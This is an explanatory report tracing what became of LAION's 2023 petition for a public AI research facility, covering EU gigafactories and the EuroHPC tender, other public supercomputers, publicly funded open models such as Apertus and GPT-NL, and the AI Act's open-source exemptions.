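| Petropoulos and colleagues, 2025 | A public centre, alongside companies | Most research and the less capable models | License the weights to approved companies or, in extreme cases, sell access only |

*A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, objects to the whole idea, partly because the name covers such different plans. Its author thought the politically realistic version was a new laboratory trying to catch up with the leading companies, which would do little for safety. Merging those companies into one project during a pause would help more, but was unlikely. The author preferred a treaty banning the most dangerous activities, followed by an inspection agency like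 the International Atomic Energy Agency. Such an agency would not need to build or publish models, so it would avoid the conflict between openness and containment, but it would give universities and small firms nothing to work with.

A laboratory that was still catching up could be more open than one in the lead, because publishing a model no more capable than those already available to download would usually add little risk. The conflict between openness and security becomes serious when a public centre builds a model better than any existing open one, which is what LAION wanted its 100,000 chips for.

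## What became of the petition and of large public computing facilities

By December 2026, governments had not built the international facility that LAION asked for. They had bought larger public supercomputers, and the European Union was looking for companies to build AI gigafactories, sites of roughly the size LAION had proposed. Industry would lead these sites, and customers could keep the models they trained there closed.

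### The petition's outcome

LAION stopped collecting signatures on openPetition on 28 June 2023, three months after launching the petition. It had collected 3,627, short of a reported target of 10,000.

LAION probably never formally submitted the petition, although the website's record is inconsistent. One entry lists it as not submitted by the petitioner, while another gives a submission date of 1 June 2023, four weeks before signature collection ended. That date could be a mistake, or LAION could have sent somebody an early version. LAION had addressed the petition to the EU and four countries, so no single parliament or ministry was responsible for replying.

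### Larger public machines

European governments jointly buy supercomputers through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), an EU body. According to EuroHPC JU's *AI Gigafactories Info session* (2026), 38 states take part and national governments match the EU's contributions. This is probably the closest arrangement to the joint funding LAION wanted, though LAION also hoped to include the United States, Canada and Australia.

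EuroHPC has added "AI factories" to its supercomputing network. These centres give researchers and companies computing time and expert help, and small firms and start-ups get the help free. By June 2026 there were 19 in 16 countries, with a total investment of €2.6 billion. The Commission had earlier put public support for AI factories at €10 billion, a figure that probably includes other supercomputers.

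The most powerful AI factory uses JUPITER, the newer machine at Jülich. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) puts JUPITER's capacity at about 24,000 H100 equivalents. On the assumptions used earlier, it could complete a GPT-4-sized training run in about 26 days if nobody else used it, compared with 17 months for its predecessor. JUPITER ranked fifth globally in November 2026, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). That ranking covers general scientific computing and omits most of the AI companies' own sites.

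The American programme mainly shares existing computers. The National Science Foundation began a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024. Government agencies lend researchers time on their supercomputers, and companies donate cloud computing and other services. The AI Alliance, an international group that promotes open AI, supported a bill to make the programme permanent. Like LAION, it argued that openness improves safety and helps smaller firms compete, but it also wanted access to powerful tools to be "secure and controlled".

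Britain's Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, opened fully in July 2025 with 5,448 NVIDIA GH200 chips, whose GPUs each train models about as fast as an H100. It would take nearly four months to complete the GPT-4-sized training run. The government promised its AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, priority access to the national computing programme that includes Isambard-AI. This gave public-sector AI safety researchers access to a large computer, as LAION had wanted, but not a secured laboratory.

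| | AI chips | Money | Ownership and membership | Must trained models be open? | Safety laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION's proposal | At least 100,000 | $1 billion to $5 billion, by Schuhmann's estimate | Public, funded by several governments | Yes | Yes, with security levels |
| EU AI factories | 19 centres, the largest with about 24,000 H100 equivalents | €2.6 billion | Mainly public, through EuroHPC | Depends on the project | None |
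| JUPITER | About 24,000 H100 equivalents | About €500 million | Public, funded by the EU and Germany | Depends on the project | None |
| NAIRR pilot | No large machine of its own | Mostly lent or donated resources, including $30 million worth from NVIDIA | American agencies and companies | Depends on the project | None, though one part handles sensitive data |
| Isambard-AI | 5,448 | £225 million | Public, British | Depends on the project | None, but priority access for a safety institute |
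| EU gigafactories, planned | 75,000 or 100,000 H100 equivalents each | At least €4 billion to €5 billion each, mostly private | Industry-led groups, with governments as customers | No such condition in the access rules | None |

JUPITER is publicly owned, as LAION demanded, but has about a quarter of the computing power LAION asked for. The gigafactories would have that much computing power but would not be publicly owned.

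### From "a CERN for AI" to a tender

Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, announced the gigafactories at a summit in Paris in February 2025. The Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025) describes four sites for training very large models, each with around 100,000 of the latest AI chips. A new €20 billion fund would help finance them. Von der Leyen called the plan a "public-private partnership, akin to a CERN for AI", which would be open to all scientists and companies, not only the biggest. The comparison is loose, because CERN belongs to its member states.

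An informal call for proposals drew 77 responses for 60 sites in 16 countries, according to the European Commission. The Commission raised the maximum number of sites to seven. The law also had to change, because EuroHPC had no mandate to support gigafactories. The new regulation took effect in January 2026, and EuroHPC opened the tender on 30 July after repeated delays.

Bidders can choose between two sizes of site. The countries below are those that offered to host a site, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories*. Eight others agreed to contribute to medium-sized sites.

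| | Medium-sized site | Large site |
|---|---|---|
| Number planned | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum capacity at opening, in H100 equivalents | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum capacity after expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money for the opening stage, per site | €100 million | €200 million |
| Further EU money hoped for, per site | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |
| Possible host countries | Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, France, Poland | Germany, Greece, Italy, Portugal, Spain |

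EuroHPC requires a large site to have the computing power of 100,000 H100s, a chip from 2022, but not that many physical chips. A company could meet the requirement with 20,000 chips that are each five times as fast. LAION and the Commission, in its 2025 announcement, both meant 100,000 of the latest chips, so EuroHPC's minimum is lower than LAION's request even though the figure is the same. EuroHPC does award points for newer and more numerous chips, so the winning bids may go well beyond the minimum.

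If all seven sites expanded only to the minimum size, they would have 600,000 H100 equivalents in total, about 40 per cent of what Epoch AI estimated for SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 alone in November 2026.

### The tender in late 2026

EuroHPC first set a deadline of 12 November. In October it extended the deadline to 3 December after receiving no bids, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The absence of bids three weeks before the original deadline is weak evidence that companies weren't interested, since they often submit large bids at the last moment.

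The second extension, on 5 November, applied only to medium-sized sites. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) gives these bidders until 4 February 2027, so that governments can finish their budget procedures and commit money. Bidding for the large sites closed on 3 December 2026.

Nokia, Telia, Nscale, Verda and Skeleton are preparing one of the bids. Stan (2026), in *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*, reported that they planned to link sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden and run them as a single facility. Under the tender, a project spread over several countries must have one site with at least 75,000 H100 equivalents after expansion, so a collection of small computers would not qualify as a gigafactory.

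EuroHPC expects to choose the winners in early 2027, and they must open their sites within 18 months of signing their contracts. They would then have up to a year to expand the sites after further public funding became available. That funding depends on an EU budget that begins in 2028, so the sites are unlikely to reach full size before 2029, six years after LAION's petition.

### Committed money and hoped-for money

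The headline investment is about €30 billion. Most of it depends on decisions that governments and companies had still to make:

- The EU has committed €1 billion for the opening stage, made up of €400 million for the four medium-sized sites and €600 million for the three large ones. National governments must at least match this. France, for example, has pledged €100 million.
- The EU hopes to add up to €4 billion for expansion, and national governments would again have to match it.
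- Private investors would supply about €20 billion.

The EU's firm commitment is therefore about a thirtieth of the headline figure. A senior Commission official calls the amount for expansion a "best estimate", because member states are still negotiating the next budget (Bertuzzi, *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies*).

Governments would spend this money on computing time. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) points out that the regulation also allowed them to help pay for the equipment, but EuroHPC chose to make them "anchor customers", who promise to buy time from a site once it opens. The companies have to raise the construction money themselves, but they can show lenders the guaranteed income from this promise. Public bodies pay in instalments over about five years and own no part of the machine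 at the end. Payments start when the site is ready, so taxpayers lose little if a company never finishes building.

The EU's spending on a site can't exceed 17 per cent of the cost of its computing equipment. With matching national money, governments could cover about a third of that cost. Bertuzzi reports that they would get a proportionate share of the computing time, but the amount depends on the price in the winning bid.

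A hypothetical large site with 40,000 H100 equivalents could supply about 1.75 billion chip-hours over five years. If the EU and the host country together spent €400 million at a hypothetical price of €2 per chip-hour, they would get 200 million hours, or 11 per cent of the site's capacity. At €1 they would get 23 per cent. A GPT-4-sized run takes about 15 million H100-hours on the earlier assumptions, so even the smaller amount would pay for 13 such runs. That would be valuable to universities, but it is much less than control of the whole machine.

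### Who may use the sites

Governments can give their share to public projects, research centres and AI laboratories of their choice. At a large site, EuroHPC plans to use 40 per cent of the initial public time for ready-made AI services, such as document analysis and translation, mainly for public offices and small firms, and the other 60 per cent for the computing platforms and tools that researchers and developers need to build models. At medium-sized sites, the split is half and half.

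A university that wanted to train a very large model would need most of a site's chips at once. EuroHPC requires a site to try to give public users an undivided block of computing for exceptionally heavy work, but only "on a best-efforts basis" and by mutual agreement. A company that had already sold the time to other customers could presumably refuse.

The companies can sell the rest of the capacity to customers anywhere in the world, subject to security screening. These customers may include hyperscalers (very large cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google), which could resell the capacity to their own users. The hyperscalers would be exempt from some of the rules meant to keep the sites under European control, but their users would still go through screening.

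LAION wanted democratic institutions to oversee the work itself, but public oversight of these sites will be narrower. Each site will answer to a Public Governance Body with one member from the Commission and one from each government authority that buys time. A site will need the body's approval to significantly change its ownership structure or strategic purpose, or to give access to foreign organisations that raise security concerns. The body will also monitor what kinds of users the site has, but the company running the site will decide which commercial projects to accept.

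### Closed models and missing laboratories

The tender's rules on access and funding do not require anyone to publish a model trained at a gigafactory. EuroHPC promotes the sites as places where companies can keep "exclusive control" of their data and proprietary models. The ready-made services may also use closed commercial models.

EuroHPC does ask for open-source software to run the machines. Bidders must plan for a European-controlled set of programs, built from open-source components where these work well enough, within four years of opening. This would make it easier to change suppliers, but it would not let outsiders inspect a model that a customer had trained on the machine.

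A government could still require openness when it gives away its own computing time. For example, it could offer a university 15 million chip-hours on condition that the researchers test their model for dangerous abilities and, if it passes, publish the weights and training data. Each government would have to decide this for itself, so the same gigafactory could produce both open and closed models.

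The tender has no equivalent of LAION's safety laboratories. Its security rules are mainly meant to protect data and equipment from hackers and foreign governments. Sites must follow EU cybersecurity law, guard their buildings and take extra precautions with sensitive work, including research with both civilian and military uses. Screening customers could keep out a hostile company, but it would not reveal that an approved university had accidentally trained a model able to help with a biological weapon. The services for public offices include safety filters and tools for checking compliance with the AI Act, which would help a town hall use a chatbot lawfully but would not replace research on dangerous systems.

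### Whether Europe needs the gigafactories

*The AI Gigafactory* (Papaevangelou and Vogiatzoglou, 2026), an essay in Internet Policy Review, questions both the need for the sites and the use of public money. It draws on a discussion with four experts in Amsterdam in March 2026. All four thought the business case was unclear because European companies seemed to have little demand for so much computing. One of them, Anushka Mittal, doubted that many start-ups wanted to develop foundation models.

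The 77 informal proposals do not settle this, because they came from groups that wanted to build gigafactories, not from prospective customers. EuroHPC asks bidders for better evidence, such as letters of intent and signed contracts from future customers, but those customers need not be European. Open Future, which endorsed LAION's petition in 2023, pointed out that the customers big enough to make a site profitable are likely to include the American cloud companies whose power the EU wants to reduce.

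The EU would depend on American suppliers as well as American customers. Stan (2026) noted in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* that the chips would still come from the United States. EuroHPC said in its June presentation that sites with American processors would have to comply with American restrictions on their use. LAION's facility would have had the same problem, since Europe had no competitive alternative to NVIDIA's chips in 2023.

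Papaevangelou and Vogiatzoglou also warn that chips ordered early could be outdated before the sites open in 2028. The tender EuroHPC has published since then deals with part of this problem, because governments pay only for a working service and EuroHPC favours the newest chips. But a government could still pay too much in later years, because it agrees prices several years ahead. The formula that Cottier and colleagues use for the falling value of AI hardware implies that the same computing would cost just over a quarter as much after four years. Rental prices may fall more slowly if chips stay scarce, but a contract that followed market prices would protect public users better.

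Another expert, Fabian Ferrari, objected to betting on ever-larger language models because this could leave less room for smaller systems and other technical approaches. The commenter signing as Thomas Dietterich made a similar objection on LAION's petition page in 2023. The objection applies to both plans, although a public owner could more easily reserve time for unfashionable research than a company that has to repay investors.

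The essay's most serious objection is about control. Papaevangelou and Vogiatzoglou describe the EU as a "minority tenant" in sites it helps pay for. They want public institutions and affected groups to choose uses that serve the public, and suggest making access to computing conditional on those uses. They share LAION's wish for democratic control but doubt that Europe needs machines of the size LAION requested.

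### Whether LAION influenced these programmes

EuroHPC based its chip figures on the capacity of existing AI factories, so their similarity to LAION's number is not evidence that LAION influenced the EU. It requires a gigafactory to have three to four times the capacity of the strongest AI factory. JUPITER, the strongest, has about 24,000 H100 equivalents, which gives 72,000 to 96,000, close to the tender's 75,000 and 100,000. The number was also an obvious choice by February 2025, because Musk's first Colossus site had reached the computing power of 100,000 H100s five months earlier.

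Several of the programmes began before LAION wrote its petition. EuroHPC has existed since 2018, and it chose Jülich as the site for JUPITER in June 2022. In the United States, Congress ordered a plan for NAIRR in legislation that became law in January 2021. The task force that wrote the plan published its final report in January 2023, recommending $2.6 billion in spending over six years. The British government announced about £900 million for a new supercomputer and AI research computing on 15 March 2023, two weeks before the petition. LAION did not give governments the idea for these plans, though it could have influenced how they carried them out.

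The gigafactories came later, so LAION could have played some part in them. CLAIRE's older campaign for an EU centre is a more likely source of the comparison with CERN. Irgens and Hoos's complaint that the Commission borrowed their terms supports this, though they have an interest in claiming the idea. But by 2025 the comparison was so common that von der Leyen's staff could have picked it up almost anywhere.

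The Commission justifies the project on its website by saying that Europe's shortage of large computing sites threatens its competitiveness and strategic autonomy. It also hopes that the gigafactories will create demand for European-designed chips. Techzine's *EU’s €20B AI gigafactory plan faces growing backlash* describes the plan as Europe's answer to Stargate, the $500 billion data-centre project that OpenAI had announced three weeks before von der Leyen's speech. These reasons are enough to explain why the EU wanted large sites quickly and let private companies lead.

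The demands that set LAION apart from other campaigners are a better test of its influence. Many groups wanted more computing power in Europe, but few also asked for open models, training data for researchers and laboratories with biosafety-style security levels. None of these three became a condition in the tender's rules on access and security. If LAION had helped to shape the plan, at least one of them would probably have appeared there.

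Neither the Commission's InvestAI announcement nor EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) mentions LAION or its petition. This is only weak evidence that the petition had no influence, because governments seldom credit campaigners when they announce a policy. A citation in a Commission working document, a record of a meeting or an official's recollection would be much stronger evidence that it did.

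LAION may have had a small, indirect effect. CLAIRE, industry groups and national governments were already pressing the Commission for large computing facilities, and LAION's April 2023 letter to the European Parliament added to that pressure. The letter's effect is hard to separate from theirs, especially since some people, including Hoos, supported both LAION's and CLAIRE's campaigns.

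## Publicly funded open models and the legal treatment of open-source AI

Since 2023, Swiss, Dutch and EU-funded teams have set out to train open models on public computers and publish them. ETH Zurich, part of the Swiss team, and TNO, part of the Dutch team, had both responded to the pause letter. In the same period, the EU finished its AI Act, and LAION lobbied for rules that open-source developers could follow.

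### Apertus

ETH Zurich, EPFL in Lausanne and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) released the language model Apertus in September 2025. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) describes two versions, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens of text in more than 1,800 languages. The team published the weights, copies of the model saved during training, the code, and scripts for rebuilding the training data.

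This makes Apertus a fully open model, but not the first. Hernández-Cano and colleagues list several predecessors, although *Compliant by design*, from the Swiss engineering academy SATW, calls Apertus "the world's first". One predecessor is BLOOM, which an international group trained on a French public computer in 2022, the year before LAION's petition. BLOOM had more parameters than Apertus but was trained on about a fortieth as much text.

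The programme behind Apertus started in December 2023 with more than 10 million GPU-hours, according to EPFL's *Swiss AI Initiative*. The ETH Domain, the group of federal universities and research institutes, has also backed it with 20 million Swiss francs. The main training run for the larger model took about 6 million GPU-hours on up to 4,096 chips. At the hypothetical price of €2 per GPU-hour used earlier for gigafactories, that run would cost about €12 million.

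The run needed 6.74 × 10²⁴ operations, about a third of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. The chips reached about 32 per cent of their peak speed, according to the earlier formula. Hernández-Cano and colleagues think they could repeat the run in about 90 days, including interruptions. If the work scaled perfectly, a run the size of GPT-4's would occupy all 10,752 chips of the Alps supercomputer for about three and a half months.

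Its developers compared Apertus with other models available for download in 2025, including OLMo 2, from the American non-profit Ai2, and Qwen2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba. HarmBench measures how often a model complies with harmful requests, so a lower score is better.

| | Openness | General knowledge (MMLU) | Coding and maths, average | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | Fully open | 69.6 | 54.4 | 31.9 |
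| OLMo 2 32B | Fully open | 77.9 | 56.7 | 22.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Open-weight | 87.5 | 74.3 | 38.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Open-weight | 86.6 | 74.6 | 10.6 |

Apertus did worse than a fully open model less than half its size in all three columns. It did better with languages, and translated between German and Romansh, Switzerland's smallest official language, more accurately than Llama 3.3. The team had not yet used the kind of reinforcement learning that other developers use to improve their models' coding and maths.

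Test conditions differ, but on MMLU Apertus was about level with GPT-3.5, two and a half years after LAION asked for open models like GPT-4. An engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses Apertus, estimated that it was about two years behind the best American models at launch, according to Ibrahim (2026), in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*

Version 1.5 of Apertus followed in July 2026, with better reasoning and the ability to process images and audio. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, said in the CSCS announcement (2026) that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". Artificialy still found it weaker than other open-weight models at tasks with several independent steps. The Zurich agency Liip had not used it for clients because its answers strayed too often from the sources it was given.

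Others found the openness worth the loss of quality. People had downloaded Apertus more than four million times by September 2026, and the developers knew of at least 70 deployments. The canton of Ticino uses it to translate official documents without sending them to a commercial provider, which is the benefit LAION had predicted for government offices. AI Singapore adapted it for South-East Asian languages because its researchers wanted to know exactly which data had gone into the model. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore told Ibrahim that full openness also rules out some data, which lowers performance.

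### How the Swiss team handled safety

Because users can remove the safeguards from an open model, Hernández-Cano and colleagues started with the training data. They filtered out toxic text, personal information, and pages from websites whose owners had blocked AI crawlers by January 2025, even if the pages had been collected years earlier.

To keep the model from reproducing its training text, the model's developers ignored some tokens when calculating its errors, so it was never trained to reproduce a whole passage word for word. They tested this by including extracts from old books in the training data up to 128 times, then giving the trained model the opening of each extract. On average, its continuations were no closer to the original text than its continuations of books that were not in the training data. The exceptions were works such as Shakespeare's plays and the Bible, which appear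 on the web in many slightly different copies.

These measures protect authors and private individuals more than they prevent deliberate misuse. The team did not try to make Apertus resist jailbreaks, and left that to whoever deploys it. It manually tested whether the model would help with weapons and other dangers, and found nothing it thought justified a delay. LAION had wanted public institutions to oversee such decisions, but the developers tested Apertus themselves.

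Alexander Ilic of ETH Zurich suggested in 2023 that researchers pay attention to the cultural background of the people who rate a model's answers. The Apertus team wrote a charter of eleven principles and surveyed people about it. On average, 97 per cent of those with an opinion agreed with each principle. But the team then used Alibaba's Qwen3 model to score the answers on controversial subjects against the charter, so some assumptions built into a Chinese company's model may have carried over to the Swiss one.

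### GPT-NL

TNO is building GPT-NL with the Netherlands Forensic Institute and SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch universities. The economics ministry provided €13.5 million, according to CIO Platform's *Dutch GPT‑NL is ready for use* (2026). The partners trained the model on Snellius, the national supercomputer, starting in June 2025. The model has 26 billion parameters, according to slides by the project team, GPT-NL (2026).

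The partners use only data that they consider lawfully obtained. Dutch news publishers supply articles, and the licence terms give data suppliers a share of the proceeds. This answers the complaint about consent that objectors made against LAION, but it probably makes GPT-NL less open. If publishers are to earn money from their articles, the team can hardly post them online for auditors, and at least some users will have to pay. When TNO launched the project, it promised an "open" model in *The Netherlands starts realisation GPT-NL, its own open AI-language model* (2023).

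Selected organisations have tested a beta version of GPT-NL since February 2026. CENL's *KB becomes launching partner of GPT-NL* (2026) gives the end of the year as the expected date for a public version. Outsiders have therefore had little chance to compare the model with leading ones. The team's slides list its main functions as summarising, simplifying text and answering questions from supplied documents, which is a much narrower aim than matching GPT-4.

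In its headline, CIO Platform quotes a description of GPT-NL as the only language model that complies with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. SATW calls Apertus the only large language model fully compatible with the AI Act and local data protection laws, so at most one of the two claims can be right.

### OpenEuroLLM

The EU's project, OpenEuroLLM, started in February 2025. Charles University in Prague coordinates about 20 universities, companies and computing centres. The budget is €37.4 million, of which €20.6 million comes from the EU's Digital Europe programme. The partners can apply for time on EuroHPC's supercomputers, so they do not spend the budget on chips.

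OpenEuroLLM's developers intend to publish open models for all the EU's official languages, along with the data and code. Their early releases were small reference models of about 2 billion parameters, which researchers use to compare sets of training data. Models this small are not expected to rival leading ones. OpenEuroLLM is separate from EuroLLM, an older project whose 22-billion-parameter model scored 65.3 on MMLU in the Apertus team's tests.

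| | Public money | Computers | Largest model | What outsiders can get | LAION's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | CHF 20 million for the wider programme, plus computing time | Up to 4,096 chips of Alps | 70 billion parameters | Weights, code and scripts to rebuild the data | None credited |
| GPT-NL | €13.5 million | Snellius | 26 billion parameters | A beta version, for selected partners | None known |
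| OpenEuroLLM | €37.4 million in total, including €20.6 million from the EU | Time on EuroHPC machines | About 2 billion parameters in early releases | Reference models, with more planned | Named as a community partner |

### Links to the replies of 2023

Apertus has the clearest link to a reply to the pause letter. In 2023 Ilic told ETH News that researchers should train new language models transparently. Hernández-Cano and colleagues list him among the advisers to Apertus, along with Andreas Krause, who had also recommended this kind of work.

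That does not show that the pause letter led to Apertus. CSCS had announced Alps in 2021, two years before the letter. When the universities launched their programme, EPFL's *Joint initiative for trustworthy AI* (2024) gave transparency, independent research and Switzerland's "digital sovereignty" as reasons and did not mention the letter. More probably, Krause and Ilic already favoured open research, and Alps made a large open model possible.

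In the Dutch case, the reply to the pause letter and the later model have only the institution, TNO, in common. The reply called for public, accountable models, and seven months later TNO had government funding to build one. At the launch, TNO emphasized sovereignty, transparency and respect for data owners. Privacy First's *GPT-NL* (2026) traces the project to a wish to find out how to develop generative AI within privacy and copyright law. TNO could have had all these reasons without the pause letter.

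LAION is not among the institutions behind Apertus. In its acknowledgments, the team thanks Hugging Face's researchers and Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, but not LAION. Schlag wrote his doctorate under Jürgen Schmidhuber (SUPSI, 2026), who supported LAION's petition, but this connection is not evidence that LAION influenced Apertus.

OpenEuroLLM has closer ties to LAION. Its launch announcement named LAION among the open-source communities it would involve, and one of its partners is the Jülich research centre, where Jenia Jitsev works. But LAION did not lead the project, and the budget was less than 1 per cent of Christoph Schuhmann's upper estimate of $5 billion for LAION's facility.

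### LAION's letter to the European Parliament

In April 2023, legislators were adding duties for general-purpose AI to the draft AI Act. Hahn reports in *Top researchers on the AI Act* that LAION sent its open letter to about nine members of the Parliament on 28 April. Schuhmann told Hahn that Max Tegmark, a founder of the Future of Life Institute, had argued for strict rules. Hahn also credits Tegmark with the category of general-purpose AI and the proposal to treat all of it as high-risk. The two sides of the pause dispute therefore also opposed each other over this law.

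LAION wanted the Act to distinguish open-source models from closed models offered as a service, and to exempt open-source models "where appropriate" from rules meant for closed ones. It argued that a single set of strict rules could make it impossible to develop open models in Europe. It said legislators should base duties on a model's actual risk, which depended on its data, computing power and intended use. LAION also called the term "general purpose AI" vague. Its supporters included the head of Germany's national AI research centre, the computer scientists Sepp Hochreiter and Bernhard Schölkopf, and Morten Irgens, who was then campaigning for CLAIRE's rival proposal.

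Schölkopf, a Max Planck director who chaired the ELLIS network, told Hahn that public research makes it possible to control AI and prevent harmful uses. He thought uniform rules that held back open-source models would make AI less transparent and less safe. He also complained that research groups wasted energy on similar training runs because they did not have access to each other's models.

Schölkopf and Jitsev emphasized different needs for public computing. Jitsev said that a training run the size of GPT-4's required one machine in one place. Schölkopf doubted that EU countries would quickly agree on a site. He wanted several clusters the size of Leonardo, an Italian supercomputer, so that one project could not occupy the only machine for months. Leonardo has nearly 14,000 A100-class chips and, under the earlier assumptions, would need four to five months for a GPT-4-sized run. Schölkopf's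 plan would therefore have suited many medium-sized projects better than an attempt to match OpenAI.

Schuhmann told Hahn that a machine with 25,000 GPUs would cost about €2 billion. At that rate, 100,000 GPUs would cost €8 billion, well above the estimate of $1 billion to $5 billion he gave Sifted.

### What the AI Act exempts

The final Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, gives developers of general-purpose models four basic duties. They must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Article 53 waives the first two for a model under a free and open-source licence if the developer publishes the model's weights and information on its architecture and use.

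The legislators' reasoning partly matches LAION's. The Act's recitals say that openly released models can ensure high levels of transparency, but that publishing a model does not necessarily reveal what it was trained on or whether the developer respected copyright, so the other two duties remain. The audits of LAION-5B support this distinction between releasing a model and disclosing its training data, since the auditors needed the data to find its faults.

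The exemption is also easier to get than LAION's definition of open source would suggest, since the Act does not require the training data or training code that LAION included. A company can keep its dataset secret, publish the weights and a summary, and still qualify. The licence matters more, because under guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025, a developer who charges for the model or restricts who may use it does not qualify. Apertus has a suitable licence, but GPT-NL's paid licence would probably disqualify it.

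The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also add models below that threshold, and developers of models above it can contest the presumption. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, including with simulated attacks, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

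Apertus used about two-thirds of that amount. A version with slightly more than 100 billion parameters, trained on the same quantity of text, would exceed the threshold. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used more than twice the threshold, so open models of that scale, which LAION's petition asked for, would have lost the exemption.

The Act does not forbid publishing the weights of such a model, but some of the duties fit open models badly because nobody can recall downloaded copies. Legislators accepted openness as a substitute for some paperwork, but not for testing.

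| LAION's request in April 2023 | The AI Act as adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Exempt open-source models from rules meant for closed services | Waives two of the four basic duties, except for models with systemic risk |
| Set duties in proportion to risk | Adds duties for models with systemic risk, presumed from computing power |
| Reconsider the term "general purpose AI" | Keeps the term and defines it |
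| Build large public research computers with a secure sandbox | Provides for regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials for companies and other developers, but no research computers |

### Who won the exemption

In July 2023, GitHub, Hugging Face, Creative Commons, EleutherAI, Open Future and LAION issued a joint paper on open source in the EU AI Act. EleutherAI and Open Future helped write it, and LAION signed it. The groups asked lawmakers not to make developers subject to the Act merely for posting AI components in a public repository, and to make duties for foundation models proportionate.

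The timing suggests that LAION's own letter had little influence on the result. Two weeks after LAION sent it, the Parliament's committees approved a text that exempted open-source components but still applied the foundation-model rules to open models. Hahn had already reported signs of a rethink in Brussels, so even this partial exemption may have been coming anyway. The exemption for general-purpose models was agreed in the final negotiations that December. By then France, Germany and Italy were pressing for lighter rules on foundation models, partly to protect European companies such as Mistral. Their governments had far more influence at that stage than LAION's letter, which was addressed to nine members of the Parliament.

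### From safety to sovereignty

In November 2025 LAION and more than 40 other organisations, including Mozilla, Mistral, Hugging Face, EleutherAI, Creative Commons and Open Future, sent President Macron, Chancellor Merz and Ursula von der Leyen a letter titled *Harnessing open source AI to advance digital sovereignty* (2025). The signatories wanted governments to buy more open-source software, fund its upkeep, release public data and train people to use it. They also asked the EU to reserve time for open-source projects on publicly funded computers such as the AI factories, but did not ask for a new facility or for safety laboratories.

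The letter lists four benefits of open source: less dependence on foreign suppliers, more competitive European firms, influence abroad, and European values. It mentions safety once, calling independent audits "key to AI's safety and security". In April 2023 LAION had put safety first among its reasons for protecting open-source AI, and a word count also shows that the emphasis on safety has declined since then.

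| | "Safe", "safely" or "safety" | "Sovereign" or "sovereignty" |
|---|---|---|
| LAION's letter to the Parliament, April 2023 | 8 | 4 |
| The joint letter, November 2025 | 1 | 11 |

The difference arises partly because the signatories wrote the second letter for a summit on digital sovereignty. LAION had written the first letter itself but was only one of many signatories to the second. The count is therefore better evidence of which argument the coalition expected European leaders to respond to than of what LAION's members believed.
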